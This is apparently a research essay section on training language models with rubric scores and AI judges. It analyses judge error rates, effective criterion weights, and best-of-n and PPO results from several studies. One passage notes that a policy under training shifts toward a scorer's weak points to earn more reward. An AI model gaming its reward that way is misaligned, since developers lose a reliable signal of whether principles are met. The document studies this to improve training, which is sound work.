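Rubric training adds up the scores on several criteria, so each criterion only partly determines which response is selected. Suppose there are five independent criteria and the policy meets each of them half the time. A perfect scorer that picks the higher-scoring of two responses raises compliance on each criterion to about 62%, compared with 75% for a single criterion. Users usually want all five met, but a policy that meets each criterion 90% of the time meets all five on only 59% of responses, if the failures are independent.

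Errors on one criterion can also hide a real difference on another. Suppose a judge recognises 94% of met criteria and catches 60% of violations, close to the estimates for Gemini 3 Pro on IF-RewardBench. It compares a response that meets all five criteria with one that breaks one of them. If it scored only the criterion that differs and broke ties at random, it would pick the better response 77% of the time. If it scored all five, its mistakes on the other four would lower this to 72%. If the judge caught only 24% of violations, as Qwen 3 32B did, these figures would be 59% and 57%.

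The judge's accuracy also changes the weights that the developer wrote. Let $h_k$ be the share of met cases of criterion $k$ that the judge marks as met, and $v_k$ the share of violations that it catches. A response that meets the criterion earns $w_k h_k$ on average, and one that violates it earns $w_k(1-v_k)$. The difference is the effective weight:

$$w_k^{\text{eff}} = w_k\,(h_k + v_k - 1)$$

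If a judge catches 60% of overlong responses and 24% of tone violations, and correctly passes 94% of the responses that meet each criterion, the multipliers on the weights are 0.54 for length and 0.18 for tone. If a developer gives tone twice the weight of length, the effective weights are 0.54 for length and 0.36 for tone. Length then counts for more, and the policy will give up tone where the two conflict. Wen and colleagues found judges weakest on style and situation constraints, so such criteria are likely to lose weight in the same way.

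### Evidence from best-of-n sampling

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the responses a reward model selects. Tülu 3 8B, with instruction tuning only, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests covering mathematics, code, general knowledge, instruction following and open-ended requests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected.

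The correlation was measured across reward models with a wide range of scores, which makes a high value more likely. It is good evidence that a very weak reward model selects badly, but weaker evidence about which of two models a few points apart selects better. The correlation was also lower for IFEval, which tests checkable instructions and is the closest of the tests to criterion-following. Malik and colleagues note that IFEval results were less correlated with the other tests too, so following exact instructions may be a separate skill.

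The choice of generator illustrates the factor $c(1-c)$. The researchers also tried three stronger generators, but too many of the 16 responses were correct, which left the reward models little to distinguish.

Wen and colleagues measured criterion-following directly. They sampled 300 new instructions from a chat platform and had one model write eight responses to each. People marked which constraints each response met. Fifteen scorers then chose a response, and the researchers recorded the share of constraints it met. Twelve of the scorers were general models, which chose twice, once by comparing whole responses and once with a checklist.

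| Scorer | IF-RewardBench, whole response (Kendall) | Constraints met, chosen by whole response | Constraints met, chosen by checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.129 | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 0.133 | 81.7% | Not applicable |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 79.6% | 81.1% |

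On IF-RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B's whole-response rankings were unrelated to the human ones, so its 79.6% constraint satisfaction rate is probably close to what a random choice would give. If so, choosing responses with Gemini 3 Flash instead of at random cut the share of violated constraints from about 20% to 15%, and choosing with the Skywork reward model cut it to 18%. These gains are modest, partly because the responses already met most constraints.

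Across the 15 scorers, the Kendall correlation between this whole-response selection test and IF-RewardBench's whole-response task is 0.83. The test's correlations with LLMBar, RewardBench 2's precise-instruction subset and the IFBench pairs are between 0.58 and 0.63. A benchmark that resembles the job a scorer will do predicts its performance better, although 15 scorers is a small sample.

Checklists helped judges rank responses on IF-RewardBench, but here 8 of the 12 general models chose better responses without one. Ties are one likely cause, because when several responses shared the top score, Wen and colleagues credited the judge with the average for those responses. The whole-response method also made 28 comparisons for each instruction, which averages out some random error. Requests from a chat platform may also contain fewer of the system prompts and long conversations where checklists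 had helped most. Most of the differences are only a point or two, so they don't show that checklists hurt.

### When good scores come with poor selections

In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 looked acceptable as a judge by the usual check but selected responses badly. It rated four responses to each of the 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. When it chose one of the four, it gained only 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have brought. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

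Most of the agreement between the judge and the reference scores came from differences between prompts, because some prompts get poor responses from every model and both gave those responses low scores. Such differences account for 81% of the variation in the reference scores but don't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. Agreement about which prompts are hard also doesn't help reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same prompt, because the differences between prompts cancel out.

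Ties made this worse. The judge used only about 20 different ratings and gave equal ones to 66.5% of pairs. With each tie counted as half right, its accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 67.6% on untied pairs. From $c = 0.5$, the compliance formula gives a gain of 2.6 points at 55.2% accuracy, compared with 8.8 points at 67.6%.

Landesberg then had the judge compare two responses directly, on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and accuracy, counting ties as half correct, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Those pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflates both accuracies. In a stricter best-of-four test with a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than rating each response separately, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. So direct comparison is worth testing but isn't a reliable fix.

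The result also depends heavily on the judge. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, Llama 3.3 70B gained 18.6% of the possible improvement and GPT-5.2 gained 69.4%.

In training, all the responses to a prompt come from one policy. Landesberg tested this only in a pilot with 24 prompts. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, but its selections achieved 2.2% of the possible improvement. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. One would expect a low gain if responses from a single model differ less than responses from several. Landesberg measured general quality rather than compliance with a criterion, and did not train a policy.

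### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting each time from the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes well-rewarded responses more likely while limiting how much the policy changes at each step. They scored each trained policy by its average on nine standard tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and Tülu 3 8B trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

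| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Flipped preferences, mildest result | 1 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
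| Flipped preferences, middle result | 1 | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Flipped preferences, worst result | 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

In the first group, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the trained policies differ by 1.2. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a slightly better policy than the one with the highest. This fits the column for scorer A above, where a weak but unbiased signal reaches nearly the same result as a strong one if training lasts long enough. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy could also have capped all nine runs at a similar level.

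The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections among 16 responses, yet they improved the policy little, even when Malik and colleagues loosened the penalty. They attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy's. They don't establish the mechanism, but one candidate is reward models' slight preference for text from their own base model's family, which could lead a Llama-based scorer to reward resemblance to Llama as well as quality. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from one's own policy's family, instead of using the released model, which counts against choosing an off-the-shelf scorer from a leaderboard.

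The three reward models trained on flipped preferences are controls. The one that scored 6.1 was far below chance, so it was systematically wrong, and its policy finished 16 points below where it started. The one near chance left its policy almost unchanged. Both results agree with the formula. But Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which makes a harmful reward model look better, because an early checkpoint may differ little from the starting policy. A final score as low as 38.0 is striking when only the best checkpoint is reported.

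These runs can't establish how a scorer's ability to follow criteria affects a policy, because the outcome is an average over nine tests and all 17 scorers are conventional reward models that received no written criteria. Frick and colleagues' nine training runs also measured general appeal, and in them higher RewardBench scores tended to go with lower-rated policies.

### From instructions to principles

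Most benchmark criteria are instructions that apply to one prompt, and a program can check many of them. A principle in a developer's document applies across prompts and takes judgment to check. For example, a principle might say that a response should not sound more certain than the evidence allows. If a user asks whether a supplement cures insomnia, one response might say that a few small trials found a modest effect, while another says that the supplement works and gives a dose. No program can tell which response follows the principle, because a judge has to know the evidence and decide how much confidence the wording conveys.

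A principle like this also applies to every conversation, but the policy may break it in only a few. If the policy already complies 98% of the time ($c = 0.98$), one selection with a perfect scorer raises compliance by at most 2 points. If those failures are the cases that matter, the developer has to find prompts on which the policy fails more often, or the training signal will be very small.

An off-the-shelf reward model usually has no input for the principle, so its $p$ depends on how often the principle happens to agree with the preferences in its training data. In AlpacaFarm, for example, people preferred the longer response 62% of the time. If the principle is to be brief, a reward model with the same preference would pick the shorter response 38% of the time, and one selection at $c = 0.5$ would lower compliance by 6 percentage points.

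Pasting the principle into the prompt may not help much. On IF-RewardBench's system-prompt instructions, reward models ordered between 48% and 53% of pairs correctly, which corresponds to a change in compliance of between −1 and +1.5 points at $c = 0.5$. Where operator and user often conflicted, Skywork-Reward-V2 ordered only about a quarter of pairs correctly. One selection at that accuracy would lower compliance with the operator's rule from 50% to about 38%.

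### Two readings of the scores

The scores may overstate the danger of training on written criteria. Benchmarks concentrate on close calls, but a policy also produces many gross failures, which scorers catch more easily. On Peng and colleagues' IFBench pairs, for example, reward models did far better when the worse response broke several constraints than when it broke one. Tests of letter and word-count constraints are also a poor guide to how well scorers judge values that the people who labelled the data cared about, such as safety. All 21 leading scorers in the updated RewardBench 2 table chose the right response on at least 88% of Safety prompts. And in Malik and colleagues' runs, reward models with middling benchmark scores still improved a policy by about 6 points.

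The scores may instead understate the problem. A benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, but a policy changes in whatever way earns more reward, which leads it to the scorer's weak points. Benchmark builders also filter out some response pairs, and those that Wen and colleagues removed include the ones where a scorer has to put the criterion ahead of quality. Judges did worst on style and situation constraints, and values such as honesty probably resemble these more than they resemble word limits.

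The evidence better supports the second reading for off-the-shelf reward models trained on written principles. The reassuring evidence about training concerns general quality, which these models learned to score, and it depends on errors that mostly cancel out. When criteria conflict with a user's request or with surface quality, the models' errors have consistently gone in one direction. Strong AI judges are better suited to this training because a developer can state the principle to them. Their main weakness is that they miss violations, as scorer B does. Training on their verdicts should remove the violations they catch but leave the ones they miss.

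### Replacing the generic scorer

A verifier function is the most direct fix for a checkable criterion. It brings $p$ close to 1, so one selection raises compliance from 50% to about 75%, and it doesn't reward polish. Wen and colleagues describe a growing body of work that uses rewards from judge models to train policies to follow instructions, and some recent methods combine these judges with programs.

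However, programs can check fewer criteria than they seem to. Wen and colleagues give the example of a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it must first find the titles in a response that may also contain an introduction and comments. Another example is a request to put every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold, which requires a reader to identify those adjectives.

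A verifier program that checks a constraint also gives full marks to a bad response that meets it, so training on the verifier alone would not reward a policy for keeping its responses good. A second scorer can reward quality, as ArmoRM does in Peng and colleagues' RewardAgent. The relative weight of the two scores then determines how much quality the policy will give up to satisfy a constraint.

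Mixing programs and AI judges in one rubric creates a further imbalance. A program's multiplier is close to 1, while the judge in the earlier example had multipliers of 0.54 and 0.18. With equal written weights, the policy will first learn the requirements that programs check and may sacrifice the others to meet them. A developer can correct for this by dividing each weight by its multiplier, $h_k + v_k - 1$, which raises the weights on the judge's two criteria by factors of about 1.9 and 5.6. This also multiplies the judge's random errors and any systematic errors by the same factors.

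The correction needs estimates of $h_k$ and $v_k$ for the policy's own responses, so people have to label a sample. If the sample contains 200 violations of a criterion and the judge catches 60% of them, the estimated catch rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The estimates also go out of date as training changes the responses. In the scorer B example, accuracy on mixed pairs drops from 80% to 63% after one round and to 51% after two, so a developer who measured it only at the start would keep training with a scorer that was barely better than chance on those pairs.
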